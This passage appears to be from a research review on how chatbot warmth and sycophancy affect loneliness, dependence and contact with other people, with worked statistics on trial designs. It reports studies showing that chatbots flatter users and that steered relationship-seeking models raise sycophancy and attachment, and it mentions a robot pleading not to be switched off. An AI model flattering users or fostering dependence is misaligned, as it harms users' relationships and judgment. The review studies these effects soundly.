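In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon universities studied *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its user too readily. They first found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They then varied this endorsement in three experiments with 2,405 participants to test how it affects someone who has fallen out with another person.

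In the most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot over eight rounds. One version of the chatbot treated whatever they had done as justified, and the other treated it as wrong. People who talked to the flattering version were 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. In two other experiments, people only imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply, and the reductions were larger, at 28% and 21%.

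These results matter for users' other sources of support, because someone who won't apologise to a sister may lose her help. A flattering chatbot can cause this without telling the user to avoid her. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain this.

The comparison cannot show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise, criticism made them more willing, or both. In a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report that they instructed the critical version to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Only a neutral reply could separate the two effects, and the researchers left one out because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

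People who had talked to the flattering chatbot were also 13% more likely to say they would consult it again about similar questions. This is a reason to worry about later reliance, but it doesn't show that anyone has trouble stopping, so the word "dependence" in the study's title overstates this result.

Flattery is also different from affection, since a chatbot can tell a user he was right without claiming to miss him. Cheng and colleagues came closer to testing affection in one of their experiments with imagined disputes, which had 804 participants. They independently varied whether the reply took the user's side and whether its tone was neutral and machine-like or warm like a close friend's, with phrases such as "I'm here for you". The warm tone had no detectable effect on participants' willingness to repair the relationship, and it did not make the reply more persuasive, whether or not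 the reply took the user's side.

That result counts against the idea that warmth gives a chatbot's words more force, at least in a single message about someone else's quarrel. But the replies contained no claims of love or need. They varied in their verdict on the user's behaviour, and although "you were in the wrong" may imply "go and apologise", it is not an instruction to do so.

### Testing affection and instructions separately

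Two other experiments each vary either warmth or directness but not both, so they cannot show whether a command is harder to refuse when it comes from a chatbot that acts like a friend. *I am here for you* (2025) compared adolescents' ratings of a chatbot that spoke like a friend and one that was open about being a machine. The friendly style made them feel much closer to the chatbot and trust it slightly more, but they found both equally helpful. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) varied how directly a chatbot discouraged people from something they meant to do. The bluntest version told them "You should not eat a large pizza with extra cheese", while another only hinted at disapproval.

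The closest test involved a robot. In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants...* (2018), Horstmann, Bock and colleagues describe an experiment in which 85 people interacted with a robot that behaved either socially or like a machine, and could then choose whether to switch it off. The robot objected to being switched off for half the participants and stayed silent for the rest, so the experiment varied social behavior and the plea separately. People were more likely to leave the robot on if it objected. But they hesitated longest when the objecting robot had behaved like a machine, whereas the social robot should have caused the longest delay if warmth strengthens a plea.

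A proper test with chatbots would need four groups, called a two-by-two design. For example, researchers could take the four replies to the man who has spent the weekend alone, send each one to a different group of lonely people, and count how many rang a relative that night. The percentages here are invented.

| | No instruction | "Call your sister tonight" |
|---|---|---|
| **No affection** | 10% rang | 30% rang |
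| **"I missed you this weekend"** | 12% rang | 45% rang |

The instruction raises the share who ring by 20 percentage points without affection and by 33 points with it. The 13-point difference is called the *interaction*, and it measures how much affection adds to the instruction's effect. Comparing only the first and last replies would show a rise of 35 points, but would not show how much of it came from the combination. De Freitas and colleagues' comparison of a needy plea with a neutral goodbye has the same limitation.

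Detecting an interaction takes many participants because an interaction depends on four averages, each with its own random error. Suppose *N* people are divided equally among the four groups and their scores have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. Each group then has *N*/4 people, so the variance of its average is 4/*N*. Adding and subtracting the four averages gives a variance of 16/*N*, so the typical error in the interaction is the square root of that, 4/√*N*.

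Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding an effect that isn't there and want an 80% chance of finding one that is. To meet both standards, the true interaction must be about 2.8 times its typical error (1.96 for the 5% test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). If the interaction is *d* standard deviations, this gives:

*d* = 2.8 × 4/√*N*, and therefore *N* = (11.2/*d*)²

For a small interaction of 0.2 standard deviations, the formula gives 56², or about 3,100 people. Detecting a difference of the same size between two groups would take about 780.

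By the same formula, Cheng and colleagues' experiment with 804 people could reliably detect an interaction only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, and the robot experiment only if it was about 1.2 or larger. The entire effect of the needy plea on how long people stayed was 0.38 standard deviations. Affection could therefore make an instruction meaningfully more effective without either experiment detecting it, so their null results are weak evidence that it has no such effect.

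An experiment with 3,100 people is feasible, since Luettgau and colleagues recruited 2,302 and kept 95% of them until the follow-up. Testing whether affection increases compliance with "Stay with me tonight" more than with "Call your sister tonight" would be much harder. That comparison needs eight groups and doubles the standard error, so detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 12,500 people.

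Researchers would also have to check that people in the affection-only group did not take "I missed you" as an instruction to stay. The message would be implausible from a chatbot they had just started using, so participants would need to use it for days or weeks before its affection could mean much to them.

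## Randomised trials lasting several weeks

Several research teams have had people talk to a chatbot every day for two to four weeks, long enough for its affection to matter to them and for their habits to change. In the trial that varied relational framing most directly, people who used a friendlier chatbot were sadder when their conversations ended but felt no more or less connected to other people. In two other trials, people who started having daily personal conversations with AI, or who kept using AI while others stopped, had less contact with other people. None of these trials varied whether the chatbot told people what to do, so they provide much better evidence on warmth than on commands.

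### Adjusting a chatbot's warmth by degrees

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's friendliness much as medical researchers vary the dose of a drug. They altered the inner workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model made by Meta, instead of using written instructions, so that participants could not undo the change by asking the chatbot to behave differently.

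A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in many layers before it chooses the next word. The researchers assembled about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a distant reply to the same message. They then searched for one fixed list of numbers that made the friendly replies more probable when added at a middle layer, and the distant replies more probable when subtracted. This list is a *steering vector*, and a multiplier, λ, sets how much of it to add:

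new internal numbers = original internal numbers + λ × steering vector

The model's internal state and the steering vector each contain thousands of numbers, but suppose they had only two, with the state at (2.0, 5.0) and the vector at (0.4, −0.2). A multiplier of 0.5 would change the state to (2.2, 4.9), a small push towards friendliness. A multiplier of −1 would change it to (1.6, 5.2), a larger push towards coldness.

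The trial used five versions of the model, with multipliers of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0 the model behaved as usual. The two versions above 0 were relationship-seeking: they joked, expressed emotion, claimed experiences of their own and showed a personal interest in the user. The two below 0 were cold and formal. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to change its manner partway through a conversation, its score for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 points on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only written instructions.

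The vector increased sycophancy as well as warmth. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a multiplier of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a slightly wider range of multipliers than the trial used. People who bonded with the warmer versions may therefore have been responding partly to agreement and flattery.

Kirk and colleagues recruited a sample of 2,028 British adults that matched the census for age, gender and race. Each participant talked to one randomly chosen version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss either their own emotional lives or British politics, and gave half a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered further questions roughly a month later.

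### Attachment, reliance and saying goodbye

Each Friday, participants in the month-long trial rated their bond with the chatbot on scales from 0 to 100. People who had used the two relationship-seeking versions scored higher on all four measures than people who had used the two cold ones.

| Weekly measure | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (*separation distress*) | +6.04 |
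| Feeling connected to the chatbot and understood by it | +10.34 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.71 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 |

These figures leave out the unaltered model. An ordinary chatbot probably falls between the warm and cold versions, so making it friendlier would probably have a smaller effect than the table suggests.

The measure of reliance is the most relevant to commands. It averaged two ratings of how much people wished they could discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. The rise of 2.71 points could therefore mean that warmth made people more likely to follow advice, or only that they wanted to talk more. Neither rating measures emotional dependence as defined earlier.

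The topic affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. People who discussed their emotional lives scored 8.61 points higher on reliance than people who discussed politics, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Part of this difference may arise because a conversation about a career produces more advice to act on than one about tax policy. The chatbot's memory of earlier conversations mostly made no difference. Even without this memory, the relationship-seeking versions gave people a stronger impression of being remembered.

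Kirk and colleagues also tested influence more directly. Each week the chatbot and the participant discussed donating part of a £5 bonus to charity, which could show whether people are more willing to donate when a friendlier chatbot raises the subject. The researchers left those results for a separate paper.

Attachment peaked at a multiplier of 0.5 and was lower at the warmer setting of 1, perhaps because people are put off when a chatbot gushes or claims a life of its own. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking rose by 0.95 points a year on a ten-point scale. The typical model released in 2025 matched a multiplier of about 0.28, so ordinary chatbots were moving towards the level that produced the strongest attachment. A model steered to 1 may resemble a companion app that declares its love early on.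 This trial suggests that the average person would become less attached to such an app than to a milder one, though people who choose companion apps may have different tastes.

People's own ratings of attachment may be unreliable, so the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. 44% chose to say goodbye, and they reported much more separation distress than those who didn't (65.6 against 35.9).

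People said goodbye most often to the moderately warm version, but many also said goodbye to the coldest, so the warm and cold versions did not differ significantly on average. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, perhaps because they had hoped for a kind reply and received a formal one. For the other versions, the figure was 2% to 3.5%.

Some goodbyes were surely just polite, as they seem to have been in the experiments with companion apps. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session, but their figure of 2.02 is an odds ratio. If 44% said goodbye after a month, it implies that about 28% did after one session, so a goodbye was about 1.6 times as likely after a month. On these figures, more than half of the goodbyes after a month might have happened after a single session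 too. The researchers did not assign people to the two trials at random, so the rest may not reflect attachment either.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure something gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after they stop enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same split in chatbot users. They used ratings of how likeable and engaging the chatbot was as a measure of liking, and separation distress as a measure of wanting.

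In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was only 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and those of the cold ones had risen. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed between the two at any stage. The narrower gap in engagement supports the worry that training on immediate approval makes chatbots too affectionate, because a company that judged by first conversations would overestimate how much its customers would enjoy the warmth a month later.

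Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week across all versions of the chatbot, and slightly faster with warmer ones. People also felt less and less understood. After a month with a warm version, people rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

The rise in distress is weaker evidence of craving than it first appears, because it came mainly in the final week, when the question meant something different. On earlier Fridays, people knew they would talk to the chatbot again on Monday, but on the last Friday they were losing it for good. They may have been sad that it was ending without having wanted it more each week.

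The same problem affects the trial's most alarming figure. Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting of the chatbot rose or fell over the month. Wanting rose while liking fell in 23.0% of participants, a pattern the researchers describe as a signal of "dependency formation". Both rose in another 45.2%. The sorting used only the direction of each change, so someone whose liking fell from 71 to 70 and whose sadness rose from 20 to 22 would show the dependency pattern, even though they might have no trouble stopping.

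The comparison between versions is more informative than the 23%, because everyone faced the same final week. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one extra person showed the pattern, a difference of about four percentage points. Among people who discussed their emotional lives with a warm version, there was one extra case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. Warmth and personal talk therefore seem to make some people more likely to want a chatbot even as they enjoy it less, but the trial does not show how many of them would later use it compulsively.

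### Why heavy users may be lonelier

The trial that MIT Media Lab researchers ran with OpenAI measured emotional dependence more directly, with questions about distress at separation and about needing the chatbot. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an "engaging" voice that was more expressive in tone and content, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

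In the first analysis, published in March 2025, people who used the engaging voice were less emotionally dependent than people who used text, after adjustment for time spent chatting. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, a later version, reports no significant effects of any assigned condition on loneliness, contact with people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

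The first analysis adjusted for time spent chatting, which can bias a randomised comparison. People with the engaging voice chatted for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, and people with text for 4.35. Adjusting for time means comparing people who chatted equally long, for example six minutes a day. That is typical with the engaging voice, but people who chatted that long with text were unusually keen and may have been more prone to dependence from the start. The voice could then appear to protect against dependence even if it had no such effect.

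Both versions of the paper agree that people who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. News coverage of the trial emphasised this result. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to chat, so this correlation is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised result would be.

A made-up trial of 200 people shows the difference. It randomly assigns 100 people to a warm chatbot and 100 to a cold one. Each group contains 50 lonely people, who score 3 on a loneliness scale and chat for ten minutes a day, and 50 less lonely people, who score 2 and chat for two minutes a day. The chatbots have no effect on anyone.

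| | Warm chatbot | Cold chatbot | Average loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ten minutes a day** | 50 people | 50 people | 3.0 |
| **Two minutes a day** | 50 people | 50 people | 2.0 |
| **Average loneliness** | 2.5 | 2.5 | |

The coin toss gives the right answer, since both groups average 2.5. In this example loneliness causes long chats, so comparing heavy users with light ones wrongly suggests that long chats make people lonelier.

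Fang and colleagues reduced this problem by accounting for how lonely people were at the start, but could not remove it. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier, go out less and talk to ChatGPT more, all because of the breakup. They also took their starting measure of emotional dependence after a week of use, so they could have missed any dependence that developed in the first few days.

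Researchers would have to assign conversation length at random to learn whether long conversations cause loneliness. Until someone does, heavy use is best treated as a possible warning sign, since heavy users may be struggling whether or not the chatbot is the cause.

### Effects on contact with other people

Fang and colleagues gave every participant a chatbot, so their trial cannot show how using one affects a person's social life, as De Freitas also points out. Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely and saw slightly less of other people, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

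In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions had no significant effect on a score that combined loneliness with social connectedness. The estimate was 0.04 standard deviations better than for cold versions, with a plausible range from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better, so a large average effect is unlikely in either direction. Emotional health did not differ between the groups. But the trial has a similar limit, because both groups spent the same few minutes a day with a chatbot. If that time displaced a phone call to a friend, it would have done so in both groups and left no difference between them. The result is therefore evidence about relational framing, but provides little evidence about displacement by chatbots in general.

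Three other trials compared chatbot use with something else. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in social health (which covers a sense of belonging and satisfaction with time spent with others) or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships.

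On days 7 and 14, the Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company, support and someone to talk to, but the difference had gone by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the stronger wish as a desire to connect with other people, which would favour the complement hypothesis. But the questions did not specify human company, so someone looking forward to their next chat with Replika could have given the same answers.

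This trial found the link, mentioned earlier, between seeing a companion as humanlike and reporting larger effects on dealings with other people. Participants who saw the companion as more humanlike also reported more positive effects, but this perception was not linked to their social health scores. People who saw the word games as humanlike also tended to report larger social effects from playing them, although less consistently. Some participants may have tended to rate everything highly, which weakens the case that a humanlike manner helps people carry social skills over to human contact.

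Only 155 people finished this trial. By the earlier reasoning about sample sizes, the smallest difference that a comparison of two equal groups can reliably detect is about 5.6/√*N* standard deviations, which here is 0.45. A chatbot could noticeably reduce people's human contact without a trial of this size detecting it.

A much larger French trial did detect harm. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of their adult participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual. People in the first group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and they ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports a sample of 12,365 and adds that the first group spent less time in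 person with friends and family, even though they found the conversations pleasant.

Before the trial, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) set out displacement and complement as rival hypotheses in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being*, and planned to test them by counting meals eaten alone and meetings with friends. The results favour displacement, and they are harder to explain away than those of Fang and colleagues because the trial randomly assigned which participants were asked to have the conversations.

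The effects may still be small. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of 0.06 standard deviations. If the number of dinners people eat alone each week has a standard deviation of 2.5, that difference would be 0.15 dinners a week, or about one more dinner alone every seven weeks. That would matter across millions of users, but each person would be far less isolated than someone who has stopped seeing friends.

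It is also unclear whether AI itself caused the harm. The control group had no daily task, so the harm could have come from thinking about personal problems every day, which people can also do in a diary. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations might in some cases reinforce grievances or prolong brooding, and so leave people less inclined to go out or ring someone. The suggestion about grievances fits the finding by Cheng and colleagues that flattering replies made people less willing to make up after a quarrel. The French researchers could not check Fréget's explanation directly, because they never saw the conversations and relied on participants to report how often they had them.

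A trial of the opposite change, giving up AI, had a matching result. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. The 14-day group became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also reported 0.18 standard deviations more in-person contact and felt better supported. Among the 442 people who answered a survey two weeks after the trial, the longer break was still linked to less loneliness.

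Relational framing probably had little to do with this, because 84.4% of participants used ChatGPT mostly to get things done. In written answers, 7.7% of those who took the longer break described asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI. Someone who asks a neighbour how to fix a tap may also stay for coffee, but a chatbot provides only the instructions. A chatbot can displace this kind of contact without expressing affection or giving commands, so a company could not prevent it by making its chatbot colder.

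Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight, and those on the longer break may have made an effort to see people or expected to feel better. Going two weeks without AI is also unusual. Even so, the two trials support each other, because taking AI away increased contact with people and adding personal AI conversations reduced it.

### A chatbot or another person

Whether a chatbot is good for a lonely person also depends on what that person would otherwise do. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-term university students. Each day, some texted another first-year student they did not know, some chatted with a chatbot called Sam and some wrote a one-sentence diary entry. The researchers built Sam to act like a caring friend who listened, validated feelings and checked in.

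Only the students who texted another student were less lonely afterwards. Chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing in the diary did, although it left students in a less negative mood than writing. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to show empathy in return to a person. Lead author Ruo-Ning Li suggests that chatbots may not give users the chance to care for someone else, much as Smith and colleagues argued.

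The comparison was not entirely fair to the chatbot. De Freitas notes that the student pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student could also become a friend on campus and introduce their own friends, a real advantage that a stranger in another country might not offer.

De Freitas also cites more favourable trials. In one, a companion chatbot eased loneliness at each session over a week, about as well as a conversation with a stranger, but the relief did not build up from day to day. In another, students who used a wellness chatbot for six weeks became less lonely than students without it and felt more connected to their university. This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can help people reconnect with others. The chatbot was designed for a different purpose from most companion apps, which may explain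 why it helped when daily personal conversations with ordinary AI tools did not.

The table compares the six main trials. The last column gives the nearest thing to human contact that each team measured.

| Trial | People | Duration | Comparison | Effect on contact with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warm or cold chatbot | No significant difference in a combined score for loneliness and social connectedness |
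| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Text, neutral voice or engaging voice; three kinds of topic | No significant difference |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games | No significant difference in social health |
| Fréget and colleagues | 12,365 | 4 weeks | Daily personal AI conversations or usual habits | More dinners alone and less time with friends and family |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 | 2 weeks | 14 days or one day without AI | More contact in person without AI |
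| UBC student trial | 296 | 2 weeks | Chatbot, fellow student or diary | Contact not reported; loneliness fell only with a fellow student |

The trials that varied a chatbot's manner found no change in users' contact with other people. The two largest differences in contact were between people who used AI and people who did not. On this evidence, time spent with AI affects human contact more than the warmth of its replies does.

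### Vulnerable users and the average participant

Most participants in these trials were not especially vulnerable, and an average over a broad sample can hide serious harm to a few. If daily conversations made 2% of users lonelier by one standard deviation, a severe change, and did not affect anyone else, average loneliness would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations. That is a third of the smallest effect the French trial was designed to detect.

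Large trials include some people at risk, but rarely enough to study separately. In Kirk and colleagues' sample, 4% already used AI every day for companionship or emotional support, which is about 80 people, or 16 for each of the five versions of the chatbot. Fréget and colleagues planned to compare lonelier participants with the rest, and their sample is large enough to do so. But they planned to count anyone who scored at least 5 on a scale from 3 to 9 as lonelier. A person who feels left out and lacking company "some of the time" but hardly ever feels isolated scores 5, and many people who are doing well fit that description.

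Recruitment can also exclude the people it is most important to study. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and someone emotionally dependent on a chatbot would be among the least likely to agree. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm, debriefed them regularly and limited conversations to ten minutes. People who talk to a companion chatbot late into the night outside a trial have none of these protections.

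The results could understate or overstate the harm to isolated people. Power-dependence theory predicts that they would become more dependent than the average participant, but they also have less human contact to lose and no fellow student to text them. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior author of the student trial, suggests that AI companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as some elderly adults. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to a chatbot and became less lonely, although a fall in loneliness over time is weaker evidence than a randomised comparison.

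Trials lasting several weeks are also too short to show whether early sadness at losing a chatbot turns into dependence, which is one reason to use studies that follow people for a year. Researchers could learn more about vulnerable users by recruiting people who already rely on a companion chatbot and making it less clingy for a randomly chosen group. Such a trial would reduce a suspected risk instead of creating one, so it would be easier to justify than giving lonely people a chatbot that begs them to stay. The researchers would need to make the change gradually, since De Freitas found that users grieved when Replika altered their companions overnight.

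## Long-term studies and surveys of contact with other people

Surveys can follow chatbot users for a year instead of a few weeks, and can include people already attached to a companion. In the two longest studies, people who used chatbots more for social purposes later felt more isolated on one measure, and people who were using companions heavily after a year spent less time with others in person. But loneliness also led people to chatbots, and the researchers did not assign anyone to use one, so it is hard to tell whether chatbot use or isolation came first. None of the studies recorded whether chatbots gave users instructions, so they provide no evidence about commands.

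### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in four countries four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that 2,149 people answered at least once. Half lived in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States, Canada and Australia. Each time, participants said how often they had used chatbots for social purposes in the past four months, and 26% to 30% reported some social use. They also answered one question about how emotionally isolated they felt and a broader set of questions about their sense of social connection.

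| Measure | Did lonelier people use chatbots more four months later? | Did people who used chatbots more feel lonelier four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| One question on emotional isolation | Yes | Yes |
| Broader measure of social connection | Yes | No significant link |

Researchers usually separate the two directions with a pair of equations, called a *cross-lagged model*:

isolation in May = *a* × isolation in January + *b* × chatbot use in January + other factors

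chatbot use in May = *c* × chatbot use in January + *d* × isolation in January + other factors

If *b* is above zero, heavier users end up more isolated than their starting point would predict, while a *d* above zero means that isolated people go on to use chatbots more. Suppose two women both rate their isolation at 5 out of 10 in January, and one uses a chatbot eight times a month while the other never does. If *b* is 0.05, the chatbot user's predicted score in May is 0.4 points higher than the other woman's. Their isolation in January cannot explain the gap, because they started with the same score.

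The model can still give misleading results if people differ in lasting ways. A shy woman, for example, may use a chatbot more than other people and also take longer to recover from lonely spells. A stricter version, the *random-intercept* model, compares each person with their own average. If she normally chats ten times a month and rates her isolation at 6, researchers check whether her rating rises above 6 after a month in which she chats fifteen times.

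Neither version rules out other changes that affect both chatbot use and loneliness. If a woman learns in March that her best friend will emigrate in June, she may start confiding in a chatbot in spring and feel isolated in summer. The friend's departure explains both, even though the chatbot use comes first. Folk and Dunn accounted for some major events in people's own lives, such as moving house or a breakup, but a survey cannot cover every relevant change. In 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, Folk warned against calling the pattern a "spiral" for this reason, and described the effects as small and about equal in both directions.

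The two measures may give different results because one changes more easily. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that chatbot use affects passing feelings of isolation more than people's stable view of their social lives. But answers to a single question also vary more by chance. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analyses were exploratory. Only 979 participants, fewer than half, completed all four surveys.

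Folk thinks people may be talking to AI instead of to someone whose company would have been more rewarding. The results are consistent with that, but the study does not directly show displacement, because a person can feel more isolated while still seeing family as often as before.

"Social purposes" covered both seeking company and asking for advice about life decisions, which could affect human contact differently. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Those who used AI to prepare for the conversation were more likely to go ahead with it than those who used AI for something unrelated. Counting both uses together in a survey could therefore hide a benefit from seeking advice and a harm from seeking company.

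### Time with other people among Character.AI users

In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring displacement by asking how much time people spent with others face to face. They surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. Their main measure, *interaction intensity*, combined time spent chatting with answers to questions such as whether people felt out of touch without their chatbots.

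People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later, but 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped. People who had used Character.AI mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to have continued. This is weak evidence against the idea that wanting a companion makes a chatbot hard to give up, although people can also keep using something because they enjoy it.

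Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Use can therefore become more personal over time. The share who described their chatbot as a romantic or intimate partner hardly changed, from 3.3% to 3.6%.

Early chatbot use had no significant direct link with wellbeing a year later, after the researchers accounted for starting wellbeing and later use. But people who were using chatbots intensively at the end of that year had slightly lower wellbeing. The researchers then examined whether less time with other people could explain this difference.

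### How much does human contact explain?

This kind of analysis is called *mediation*. It estimates how much of a link between two things runs through a third, by multiplying the two steps. People whose interaction intensity was one standard deviation higher spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person. People who spent one standard deviation more time with others had wellbeing 0.14 standard deviations higher. The part of the link that runs through human contact is therefore:

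−0.17 × 0.14 = −0.024

Zhang and colleagues report this as −0.02. Intensity also had a direct link of −0.06 with wellbeing, separate from the one through contact. The two add up to about −0.08, so contact accounts for about 28% of the total (0.024 ÷ 0.084). The same calculation gives similar results for the other two measures of chatbot use.

| Measure of chatbot use | Link with time in person | Link between time in person and wellbeing | Part that runs through contact | Remaining direct link | Share that runs through contact |
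|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction intensity | −0.17 | 0.14 | −0.024 | −0.06 | 28% |
| Companionship | −0.14 | 0.15 | −0.021 | −0.05 | 30% |
| Willingness to share personal matters | −0.15 | 0.15 | −0.023 | −0.05 | 31% |

The researchers conclude that lower wellbeing was "mainly explained" by less contact in person, because the direct links were no longer statistically significant once they included contact. But an estimate can lose significance without getting much smaller. For intensity, the link shrank only from −0.08 to −0.06 (plausible range −0.13 to 0.01), so on these numbers contact explains less than a third of it. Among the 331 people who still used chatbots, the direct links for intensity and for sharing personal matters were significant even with contact included.

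Even that third may not be displacement. The researchers asked about human contact only in the second survey, when they also measured later chatbot use and wellbeing, so they could not tell whether anyone's contact had fallen. A man who moved to night shifts a month before the survey might see fewer people, chat more to fill the time and feel worse. In the model, his chatting would count as the cause of his reduced contact, although the night shifts came first. Multiplying the steps gives the size of the path through contact only if chatbot use reduces contact, which the calculation cannot test.

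The link between contact and wellbeing is also partly due to the choice of questions. Three of the six wellbeing items were about loneliness, a sense of belonging and support from others, and people who see more of their friends would probably score better on those.

To check whether timing mattered, the researchers simulated use between the surveys by mixing people's first and second answers in different proportions. Chatbot use was associated with lower wellbeing in every mixture, which they take as a sign that the result is robust. But the link was weakest when the mixture relied mostly on the first survey. This could mean that recent use lowers wellbeing, or that people chat more when they feel low.

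The link with contact was small. People reported their time in person on a six-step scale, from under ten minutes a day to more than three hours. If those answers varied as much as the answers about time spent with chatbots, 0.17 standard deviations would be about a quarter of one step, for example a quarter of the way from "31–60 minutes" to "1–2 hours". Many people could lose that much contact without noticing, although a few could lose far more than the average.

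The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because they had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. Those who returned had lower wellbeing at the start and used chatbots less intensively than those who did not. Average life satisfaction was 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey and 4.41 in the second, but the second average covers only those who returned, so the difference is not evidence that chatbots made people less satisfied.

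The researchers used a Heckman correction, which uses each person's first answers to estimate their chance of returning and adjusts the later results for it. The correction is less useful for changes after the first survey. Someone who became absorbed in a chatbot and someone who made new friends and forgot about it might both have ignored the second invitation.

### Sharing personal matters and having few friends

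*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), an earlier paper by the same group, studied 1,131 American Character.AI users at a single point in time. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to use chatbots mainly for companionship, and they shared more personal matters with the chatbots. People who wanted companionship had lower wellbeing than other users, but people who used chatbots more intensively overall had higher wellbeing.

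The link between companionship and lower wellbeing was stronger among people who shared more. In the researchers' model, the difference in wellbeing between companionship users and others was −0.28 at an average level of sharing, and it changed by −0.38 for each standard deviation above that:

average sharing: −0.28

one standard deviation more: −0.28 − 0.38 = −0.66

one standard deviation less: −0.28 + 0.38 = +0.10

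Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* points out that this is the reverse of what usually happens between people. The researchers suspect that chatbots cannot share anything of their own in return and may respond badly to painful subjects. But the pattern appeared only when they classified people by their stated main reason for using chatbots, and only 11.8% of participants, about 133 people, chose companionship. The pattern was weaker and not significant when they used people's own descriptions of the relationship instead.

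The researchers also examined 4,664 chat sessions donated by 237 participants. Of the conversations in which people shared the most, 60.8% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent". This suggests another explanation for users' low wellbeing, since people in such distress would probably have low wellbeing whether or not a chatbot was harming them.

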